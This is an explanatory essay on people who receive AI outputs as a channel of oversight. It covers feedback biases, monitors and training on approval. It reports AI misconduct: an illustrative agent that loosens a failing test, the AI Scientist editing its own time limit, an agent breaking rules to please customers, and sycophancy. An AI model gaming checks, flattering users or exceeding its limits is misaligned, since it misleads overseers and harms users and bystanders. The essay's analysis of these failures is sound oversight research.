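# The people who receive AI outputs as a channel of oversight

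## What does it mean for the recipients of AI outputs to oversee AI?

Recipient oversight of artificial intelligence means using the reactions of people who receive an AI system's work to learn how the system behaves and to correct it. These people include code reviewers, colleagues, clients and customers. Few of them have the job of supervising AI. They want the code, report or hotel booking for their own purposes, and they keep some outputs, fix or discard others, and occasionally complain. These reactions appeal to developers largely because many of them are cheap to collect, but it is harder to say how useful they are.

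Suppose a company sells invoicing software to small shops. One of its engineers asks an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a terminal, a browser or email) to make the invoice page load faster. The agent works for two hours and changes fourteen files. Its changes break the rounding of sales tax, and when a test fails as a result, the agent loosens the test instead of fixing the rounding. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that someone reviews before it goes in. A colleague of the engineer reads the agent's summary, skims the changes, sees that the automatic tests pass, and merges the pull request. The page now loads faster, but three weeks later a baker finds that her invoices are a few cents off and writes to the company's support desk.

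The colleague and the baker are both recipients, meaning people who receive an AI system's output and can use it, change it, reject it or complain about it. The baker receives it indirectly, through a product, and may not know that an AI wrote any of it. The merge and the complaint are both part of the acceptance signal, the record of whether recipients kept, edited, merged, returned, rated or reported outputs. The merge is also implicit feedback, which a developer infers from what people do rather than from ratings it requests. A developer that counts merges will count this one as approval, even though nobody asked the colleague whether the work was good.

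Other parties watch AI systems too. An appointed supervisor is assigned to watch the agent and ideally has the time and authority to stop it. A paid rater scores or compares outputs but has no use for them. An automated monitor is an AI system that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags what looks wrong. It could have read all two hours of the agent's work, whereas the colleague read a page. There are also bystanders, people or organisations that an agent's actions affect although they never asked for or received its output. Suppose the agent, while testing its changes, fetched exchange rates forty thousand times from a hobbyist's website and knocked it offline. The hobbyist is a bystander and may not know that an AI did it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) raised this problem and proposed identifiers that would let third parties know when they are dealing with an agent.

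The colleague is a slightly awkward fit, since reviewing code is part of the job. But that duty is to check the product, and nobody made the colleague responsible for finding out whether the agent loosens tests.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) define oversight of agents as supervising them so that people can recognise and address their failures. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they argue that overseers must know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. The baker can do almost none of this, and she is three weeks late, so calling her an overseer stretches the word. Recipients seem able to help recognise failures, but somebody else has to do the rest. Passi and Singh also warn against relying on users as the safety mechanism without giving them the means to supervise, which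 leaves them to take the blame for failures that other people shaped.

A developer can train a model on the acceptance signal, so that outputs like the ones people kept become more likely, or use the signal as an alarm, so that an engineer investigates an odd complaint or a cluster of returns. Training uses a great many reactions, and no single one matters much. An alarm may need only one, provided it is right and somebody reads it. The baker's email is nearly useless as training data but very useful as an alarm. The colleague's merge raises no alarm, and a developer who trains on it rewards the loosened test.

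### From fault to correction

A recipient's reaction can correct a fault only if several steps happen in order. The fault must be visible in what the recipient gets. The recipient must notice it, attribute it to the system rather than to their own typing or their bank, and report it. Someone must then act on the report. The percentages below are illustrative, and each is a share of the faults that made it through the step in the row above.

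| What has to happen | In the invoice case | Share that gets through | Left of 1,000 faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault shows in what the recipient gets | The totals are off by a few cents | 60% | 600 |
| The recipient notices | The baker compares them with her own records | 30% | 180 |
| The recipient puts it down to the AI system | She blames the software, and the company traces the error to the agent | 50% | 90 |
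| The recipient reports it | She writes to the support desk | 20% | 18 |
| Someone acts | An engineer investigates | not assumed | 18 at most |

So 1,000 faults produce 18 reports, or 1.8%. In this example, checkers notice 18% of faulty outputs (the detection rate), and 10% of the faults they notice reach someone who can correct the system (the reporting rate).

Because the shares multiply, improving only one of them helps less than one might hope. The developer would hear of 90 faults if every recipient who blamed the AI also reported the fault, or 60 if recipients instead noticed every visible fault and nothing else changed. Even if recipients did everything perfectly, 400 faults would still go unreported because they left no trace in anything the recipients saw.

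Whether 18 reports are enough depends on whether the thousand mistakes share a cause. If they all come from one bug, the developer needed only one report. If they are unrelated, 982 of them go uncorrected. And if an agent makes a mistake only once, the developer has a 1.8% chance of hearing about it. The averages also combine very different faults. A program that crashes on opening gets through nearly every row of the table, while a loosened test may never get past the first.

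Passi and Singh describe a real example of that sort. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system it had built to automate research from the idea to the written-up result. The company's team limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster, as it should have. The team found this during testing, but a scientist who received only the finished results would probably have seen no sign of it.

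In the bottom row, an engineer can act on the baker's complaint in two ways. The obvious one is to fix the rounding, apologise and close the ticket, which corrects only the output. The other is to tell the agent's developer. Until someone does, the agent will go on loosening tests for other companies, and the invoicing company has no particular reason to report it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

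Political scientists studied a similar problem decades ago in how Congress oversees executive agencies. Congress gives agencies wide powers, and its members seemed to spend little effort checking how the agencies used them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that this did not prove a lack of control, because Congress can oversee agencies in two ways. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to find violations and to discourage them by being seen to check. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

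The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the yearly budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its fire alarm is the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' hospitals, where news outlets and the department's inspector general reported the delays and Congress then investigated and legislated. (An inspector general is an official auditor, so even the textbook alarm had some patrol in it.)

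The main argument for alarms is that they require less time and effort from Congress. Patrolling takes time and, as Lupia and McCubbins (1994) point out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, reduces the benefit of delegating. With alarms, the people affected do the watching. Together they can cover more activity in more depth than Congress could, and Congress can focus on problems that someone has already found. An agency that expects complaints may also behave better before anyone complains.

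This framework applies fairly directly to AI. A developer that runs an automated monitor or reads samples of an agent's work is patrolling, while one that waits for bug reports and cancelled subscriptions is relying on alarms. Deterrence carries over least well. An official can read the newspapers and fear a hearing, but a complaint about an AI system changes its behaviour only if someone retrains it, rewrites its instructions or narrows its permissions.

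Fire alarms work only under certain conditions. The most obvious, which is part of the definition, is that Congress has to build the system. An overseer has no fire alarm if it merely waits, with no address for people to write to and nobody to read their letters.

People outside also have to be able to see the conduct. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, looked at the oversight of American intelligence agencies, whose conduct outsiders mostly cannot see. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, told them that intelligence is "a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. The National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails came under public scrutiny only after a leak to the *New York Times*. A person who receives a pull request from an AI agent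 is in much the same position, because they can't see what the agent did during its two hours in a terminal. One large difference is that the companies running agents for users, as Chan notes, tend to have access to everything that goes into and comes out of them. Subject to privacy, such a company can inspect this material whenever it likes, which makes patrolling a more realistic option for it than it was for Congress.

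An overseer also has to decide whether to believe an alarm because, as Lupia and McCubbins observe, anyone in a position to inform the overseer can also mislead it. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, draws on their model to give three reasons to trust a report: the sender gave something up to make it, the sender would be penalized for lying, or the sender is known to want what the overseer wants. All three have counterparts in software. A customer who spends an afternoon writing down how to reproduce a bug has given up time. A long-standing client has a reputation to lose by lying. A customer who wants a refund may be truthful, but their interests differ from the developer's, so the developer has less reason to trust the report.

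Honest people complain selectively as well. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) discusses a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when it refuses them a benefit but never when it grants one they did not deserve. Students likewise complain to a professor about an unexpectedly low grade but not about an unexpectedly high one. Users will probably protest when an AI system wrongly refuses a request but say nothing when it gives their business plan undeserved praise. This is one of several biases in what recipients see and report.

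Cameron and Gordon also describe the opposite problem, in which someone raises the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening. Suppose, to extend the illustrative figures, that an AI system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are faulty and lead to the 18 reports above. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the 99,000 sound outputs draws a mistaken complaint. That makes 99 mistaken complaints against 18 correct ones, so a complaint is right about 15% of the time. Engineers might tire of complaints that are usually wrong, but each one still raises the chance that the output is faulty from 1% to about 15%. When nobody complains, that chance falls only to about 0.98%. Lupia and McCubbins use "learning" to mean updating a prior belief, and in this example a developer learns a good deal from a complaint but almost nothing from the lack of one.

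### What a recipient is able to judge

All of this assumes that recipients can tell good work from bad. Economists classify the qualities of a product by when buyers can judge them. Nelson (1970) distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspecting the product before purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer cannot determine until later. The style of a dress is a search quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives wine as an example of a product whose qualities buyers learn only by consuming it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. In car repair, the usual example, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

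Strictly, these are types of quality, and a single product can have all of them, as the agent's pull request did. Anyone could see before merging that the page loaded faster, but the rounding error appeared only in use. If the agent had also left the shops' customer records readable to outsiders, the baker and the colleague might have had no occasion to discover the flaw for years, and a thief might well have found it first.

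How an output is classified also depends on the recipient. A translation into Portuguese has search qualities for a reader who knows both languages, because they can check it against the original. A reader who knows only Portuguese can judge whether it is fluent but has to trust that it is accurate. People often ask AI systems for work they could not do themselves or do not want to spend time on, so a good part of it falls towards the credence end.

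Fire alarms suit search and experience qualities, though with an experience quality the alarm comes only after the output is in use, and someone has to trace the problem back to its source. With a credence quality there may be no alarm, and more complaint forms would not help. Finding problems with credence qualities requires a patrol, in which someone with the necessary expertise and access checks for them.

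Long tasks make this more pressing. When Chan wrote in 2024, agents were fairly rudimentary and could manage tasks such as calendar entries and basic web searches, which a user can check at a glance. By 2026, Passi and Singh report, agents were moving into daily use, running code, editing documents and working across several connected systems from a single instruction. The user often sees only the final result, and Passi and Singh found that it may not show the shortcuts, substitutions and assumptions the agent made along the way. A user could in principle review every action, but an agent that needs this has lost most of its practical value. So people check the result instead, and they tend to check less carefully as they see more good results.

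## What does an acceptance or a rejection reveal, and how is it biased?

People who rate an output or complain about it are giving feedback deliberately. Edits, merges, repeated requests and returns are implicit feedback, which a developer can easily misread.

| What the developer records | What it suggests | Why else it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The answer was good or bad | The answer agreed or disagreed with the person |
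| Edits before use | The changed parts were wrong | The person likes their own wording better |
| How much text or code survives | What remains is useful | Nobody has looked at it since |
| A merge | A reviewer found the change good enough | The tests passed and the reviewer was busy |
| The same request again, reworded | The first answer missed the point | The person now wants something different |
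| A return or refund | The work failed | The buyer no longer needs it |
| A complaint | Something went wrong and it mattered | The person misunderstood the product |

A thumbs-up may come within seconds, whereas it takes weeks to see whether a product is returned or code is kept, and by then some faults have shown up in use. Which record is better depends on what the AI developer wants to know. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler et al., 2022) studied GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than measures of how long the code lasted. But programmers can feel productive even when the code they accept has faults, such as producing incorrect invoices.

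### What users can add

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides the best evidence that reactions carry information. The study started with 500 hard questions, mostly about code, mathematics and logic, and a strong model's answers to them. A second model then damaged each answer in four ways: it swapped cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name with a related but wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account.

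Two models then tried to repair each damaged answer, with or without a comment from a simulated user. The larger model repaired 86.3% of the answers without a comment and 95.6% with a comment that explained the fix. The smaller model repaired 49.2% without a comment and 80.8% with the explanation. A comment saying only that the answer was wrong, which conveys about as much as a thumbs-down, raised the no-comment rates to 89.7% for the larger model and 59.5% for the smaller one.

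They also tried 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations, where the share of issues resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. These gains are harder to interpret because answers were graded on whether they dealt with the user's comment, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read it. People checking the automatic grading also agreed with it only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the damaged answers.

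The title makes a stronger claim, that users notice things models cannot. To test it, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, and asked an AI judge to choose between the two revisions. The judge should have picked the repaired answer every time. With the larger model's revisions, it did so in 54.6% of cases with damaged answers and 34% of cases from real conversations. It seemed to reward improvements in style over corrections. With the smaller model's revisions of damaged answers, it picked the repaired one 80.9% of the time, probably because the faults that the smaller model failed to fix without feedback were easy for the judge to see.

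Users' reactions matter for oversight because an automated monitor may miss the same faults as the system it watches, whereas a user who ran the code and saw it crash knows it failed.

### Acceptance as a standard of quality

Some benchmarks now use acceptance as their measure of good work. Older coding benchmarks relied on automatic tests. But when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests, they would have turned down many that pass such tests. (Maintainers are the people who decide what goes into a shared software project.)

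*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to test whether a maintainer would merge an AI's code change. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed the flaws that would make them reject a change. A change with any of those flaws scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the maintainers' criteria it meets, including softer ones such as readability.

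Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the requirements and used larger tasks than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2's fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, moving it from third place to last among the six models compared. So how often a model's work is accepted depends a good deal on who is judging it and what they require.

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its model of that name, lists the model as scoring highest on FrontierCode 2.0 with 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon with 41.1%. The page also gives results on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in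 October 2025.

These benchmarks are good evidence that acceptance can be a demanding standard, but weaker evidence about the reactions developers collect every day. FrontierCode judges code with tests and AI graders rather than recording actual merges. An expert spent a working week writing and checking the criteria they apply, whereas the colleague in the invoice example skimmed a summary.

### Mixed results from training on complaints

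Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success using ordinary reactions. They studied two public collections of chats. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, while LMSYS-chat-1M users were mostly trying out and comparing models. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common (30 of 34 second messages in WildChat contained some), but little of it was praise. Users mostly rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing.

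These reactions were difficult to identify at scale. An AI model using Liu and colleagues' improved instructions found only about 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and about 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Some of the noise therefore comes from the model's errors rather than from the users.

For the main experiment they collected 20,000 conversations for each condition and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the users' requests. In one condition the requests were a random selection. In another they were requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, and in a third GPT-4o-mini also saw the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers and scored them on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. These are the results with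 WildChat data:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but clearly worse results on the complex requests. With LMSYS data, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said follows those requests less closely.

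Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute negative findings of this kind to the grading, because an AI model graded both benchmarks and may have missed real improvements. This remains a conjecture, since they tested only how well models revise answers and did not repeat the training. The two papers may disagree less than their titles suggest, because a complaint helps a model fix the answer it is about, but it is less clear whether it teaches the model anything useful about other people's requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 47.9% of the negative feedback in real conversations would apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement rather than pointing out a mistake.

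### What one reaction is worth

Some illustrative figures show how much a developer can learn from a single reaction. An AI system gets 5% of its outputs wrong. Recipients reject 40% of the faulty outputs, and also 10% of the sound ones, perhaps because they wanted a vegan recipe. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
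| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a fault once the reaction is known, amounts to reading down the columns:

- Chance of a fault after a rejection: (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.020 / 0.115, or about 17%.
- Chance of a fault after an acceptance: (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.030 / 0.885, or about 3.4%.

A rejection more than triples the chance that an output is faulty, while an acceptance lowers it only from 5% to 3.4%. An acceptance changes the chance so little because recipients accept most outputs, including 60% of faulty ones and 90% of sound ones. If they rejected 90% of faulty outputs instead of 40%, an acceptance would lower the chance to about 0.6%.

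Because only 17% of rejected outputs are faulty, rejections are much more useful for raising an alarm than for training. An engineer who examined all 115 rejected outputs would find 20 faults, compared with about 6 in 115 outputs picked at random. But a developer that trained the model to avoid everything recipients rejected would mostly be training it to avoid sound work. Recipients accepted the outputs with the other 30 of the 50 faults, so an engineer or developer who used only the rejections would miss them.

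With thousands of reactions, the developer could watch the overall rejection rate instead. If the system got worse and 10% of its outputs were faulty, the rate would rise from 11.5% to 13%. Over 10,000 outputs, that is 150 extra rejections, too many to explain by chance. But the rate would rise by the same amount if the system hadn't changed and recipients had become slightly fussier, rejecting 11.6% of sound outputs instead of 10%. Collecting more reactions would not help the developer distinguish the two causes.

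The developer doesn't know the 40% or the 10%, and both vary with the kind of fault and recipient. Several well-known biases also affect them.

### Who responds, and what silence means

Most users never press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. When Claude users do, they share the whole conversation with Anthropic, which notes that these users may not be typical and probably choose conversations that were unusually good or bad. If dissatisfied users are more willing to give ratings than satisfied ones, the results can be badly skewed. For example, if 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them press thumbs-up, while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer receives nine positive ratings and ten negative ones.

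The mix of conversations that people rate also changes over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 rated conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with these signs made up a growing share of the sample between late 2024 and late 2025. They may have become more common, or people may have had fewer basic failures to complain about as models improved, which would leave everything else as a larger share of the ratings. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

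The same reaction can mean opposite things in different groups of users. Liu and colleagues scored the quality of users' requests and found that praise tended to come after the best-written requests in WildChat but after the worst-written ones in LMSYS. Many of those LMSYS users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage it.

People who say nothing may not approve of an output. The baker said nothing for three weeks because she hadn't noticed the error. Politeness can also mislead a developer. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a small AI model built to read customers' reactions in a simulated shop. One customer, whose shopping agent had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The model gave this reaction its top score for success.

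Kongsilp then built a version that first checks whether the customer has given a clear verdict on the result. Silence, thanks for the effort and moving on to something else no longer counted as a verdict. The share of polite complaints and give-ups that the model classified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. But the model also recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%, so it had fewer reactions to learn from.

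Reading customers more accurately did not help when they couldn't see the outcome. In a second simulation, an agent changed bookings and orders in a database that was hidden from the customer. The model found satisfied customers in 34 of 292 conversations, but the agent had failed in 20 of those 34. The customers were sincerely grateful, as the model had judged, but they were wrong about what the agent had done. When Kongsilp let agents learn from such customers, 80% of the conversations that the model accepted as good examples were failures. AI systems played all these customers, so the exact rates may not carry over to people.

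### Work that nobody used

When a reviewer rejects a pull request, the code usually doesn't run, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this situation, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so its records cannot show how many of the defendants kept in jail would have returned.

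In the Bayes example, a developer could check the 3.4% by following accepted outputs for long enough, provided the faults eventually surface, but it could not check the 17% this way because the rejected outputs are gone. If the colleague had rejected the invoice change for touching too many files, the only recorded reason would be its size. Nobody would have learned about the rounding error or the loosened test, and the agent might well have repeated both in its next, smaller pull request.

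Developers can learn about rejected outputs more easily than courts can learn about jailed defendants, because they can run rejected code in a test environment or pay an expert to grade a sample of discarded reports. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a cheaper method that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If judges receive similar cases, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict one would have jailed, and what those people do supplies some of the missing outcomes. A developer could compare strict and lenient reviewers in the same way, but would still learn nothing about the changes that even the most lenient reviewer rejects.

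### Polish and agreement

Recipients can judge an answer's presentation more easily than its accuracy. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) analysed votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Longer answers tended to win, formatting had a smaller effect, and adjusting for both changed the ranking of the models. The adjustment may go too far, since a longer answer sometimes contains more that is worth reading. Even annotators whom Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked to compare revised answers struggled to keep track of small details in such long texts, and a customer in a hurry will probably do worse.

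People also like answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of risk in conversations with Claude: that a user would come to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution or wrote out the exact messages for a user to send to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. But conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

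If recipients approve of outputs with a particular kind of fault more often than sound ones, then by Bayes' rule, a thumbs-up is slight evidence of that fault. A developer who reads approval as a sign that an output is sound will become more confident in the wrong conclusion as they collect more approvals.

Users gave well below average ratings to conversations where they seemed to have acted against their own values and come to regret it, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them gave high ratings, presumably because they still held the beliefs. Asking for ratings again a month later might therefore identify the regretted messages but not the false beliefs.

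Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the pattern held across every subject the researchers checked, from relationships to business. If users had noticed these risks and disliked them, that should have shown up in the ratings.

### Faults that suit the recipient

Some recipients gain from the faults they see, like the students who keep quiet about an unexpectedly high grade. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube, and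 sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money.

The agent was doing well if measured by acceptance, because customers kept buying and had little reason to return a free tungsten cube. One customer did ask why it offered an employee discount when nearly all its customers were employees. The agent announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. These customers knew they were part of an experiment, and some were clearly testing the agent for fun, so they may have pushed harder than ordinary shoppers would. But ordinary shoppers might also keep quiet about a low price.

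Kongsilp's simulation of airline customers shows how large this bias could be. The model detected a satisfied customer after 6% of the tasks that the agent completed correctly and after 30% of those it failed. The number of conversations was small, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Some of those customers wanted things that the airline's rules did not allow, so the agent could satisfy them by breaking the rules when the correct response was to refuse.

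In these examples the harm fell on the business running the agent, which can at least check its accounts. It can also fall on strangers. Liu and colleagues found that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when they read them, they saw that users tended to praise a model for not refusing something improper. Anyone harmed by the answer was not in the conversation. Similarly, the hobbyist whose website the invoicing agent knocked offline could not reject the agent's pull request, and everyone who could reject it got a page that loaded faster.

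### Corrections from search engines

Search engines have dealt with some of these problems for decades, because clicks are also implicit feedback. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka et al., 2005) tracked people's eyes as they used Google. People looked at the top results most, and they tended to click the first one even when it had been secretly swapped with the second. A click is therefore a poor measure of how good a page is. But if someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, the third probably looked better to them than the other two. The paper proposed reading clicks as relative preferences of this kind, and found these reasonably accurate on average.

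The same idea works for AI outputs. A person who asks for a second answer and uses it has shown that they prefer it to the first, and someone who edits a paragraph usually thinks the new version is better. Comparing reactions from the same person also reduces the effect of some people being fussier than others. But the developer can't tell from a preference whether either answer was sound. The bias toward polish and flattery also remains, since a person can prefer a flattering answer as easily as they can give it a thumbs-up.

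Another correction gives more weight to reactions that were less likely to occur. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2017) describes it for search. If people look at the first result 80% of the time and the fifth 20% of the time, a click on the first counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a click on the fifth as 1/0.2, or 5. On average, this makes up for the clicks the fifth result lost when people didn't look at it. Likewise, if reviewers read a quarter of an agent's pull requests closely and report every fault they see in those, each report should count as four faults.

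The method depends on knowing those probabilities. A search engine can estimate them by shuffling its results and watching how the clicks change. A developer could plant known faults and count how many recipients report, but a reviewer may be good at spotting slow code and bad at spotting a loosened test, so each kind of fault needs its own estimate. Rare reports also make the result very unstable. If recipients report one fault in a hundred, a single report counts as a hundred faults, and without that report the estimate would be zero.

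Giving extra weight to reports can't correct for faults that recipients have no chance of seeing, because nobody reports them. The method also ignores motive when it assumes that people who see a fault will report it. Project Vend's customers saw the discounts and used them. An estimate based on how many customers noticed the prices would have missed the problem, which was clear from the shop's accounts.

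## What happens when a model is trained on its recipients' approval?

Biased reactions do limited damage while a developer only reads them. Once the developer trains a model on them, the biases shape the model's outputs, which changes what later reactions mean.

### From a reaction to an updated model

Developers usually train a model on its recipients' approval with reinforcement learning. They give each output a number, called a reward, based on how recipients responded, and adjust the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The process is a loop in which the developer records what people did with each output, turns that into a reward, updates the model and releases the new version, which people then react to.

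The code editor Cursor runs a simple version of this loop. Its Tab model suggests edits as a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept one. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

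0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the reactions for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) suggests that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, so what they gained was mainly fewer useless interruptions. That is a real improvement, and it helps that a programmer can judge a small edit at a glance.

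Most products get far fewer reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, therefore trained a second model on a million examples to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. A predictor like this, called a reward model, can score replies that no user has seen. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each request, and Meta trained it on the one with the highest score.

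### Approval and value

Let A be the approval an output receives, V its value to the people it affects, and B the difference, so that A = V + B. B includes everything that changes approval without changing value, such as flattery, polish or a well-hidden failure. The developer wants to increase V but can only measure A.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training changes any property of a model's outputs. They considered a standard method that raises the reward but penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, each possible answer y to a request ends up with

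new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(βA(y)) / Z

where β is the strength of the training and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For weak training, the average of any property g changes by roughly

β × Cov(g, A) = β × [Cov(g, V) + Cov(g, B)]

The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with more of one quantity tend to have more of the other. If g is a fault that appears in a share p of the answers, the change is β × p(1 − p) × (average approval with the fault − average approval without it). The fault therefore spreads whenever answers containing it get higher average approval, however much harm it does.

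Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this changed the trained models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little sycophancy to amplify, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. But a mild training run that goes well doesn't guarantee that a stronger one will, because a few bad answers with extremely high scores can come to dominate. They also derived a correction, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. A developer has to recognise the fault to use this correction, and a loosened test is probably harder to recognise than agreement with a false claim.

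Training on approval also weakens approval as an alarm. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 outputs were faulty, and recipients rejected 20 of those and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Suppose the 20 fail so obviously that everyone rejects them, while the other 30 flatter the recipient and nobody does. For simplicity, treat all 1,000 as possible answers to one request, and let A be the chance of acceptance. The developer trains hard enough to multiply the odds of a certain acceptance against a certain rejection by ten. The formula then gives:

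| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults per 1,000 outputs | 20 | 3 |
| Flattering faults per 1,000 outputs | 30 | 38 |
| Sound outputs per 1,000 | 950 | 959 |
| Share of faulty outputs that recipients reject | 40% | 6% |
| Chance of a fault after a rejection | 17% | 2.6% |
| Chance of a fault after an acceptance | 3.4% | 4.2% |

The training did some good, cutting the faults from 50 to 41. But an engineer who investigates rejected outputs will now find fewer faults than one who picks outputs at random. This reversal depends on recipients liking the 30 faulty outputs. If they treated those outputs just like sound ones, training would hardly increase the number of such faults, and a rejection would still be a weak sign of a fault.

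The incentive to hide faults is strongest when a model cannot do what the user asked. It can either admit the failure, which users tend to dislike, or make it look like success.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened. The company attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

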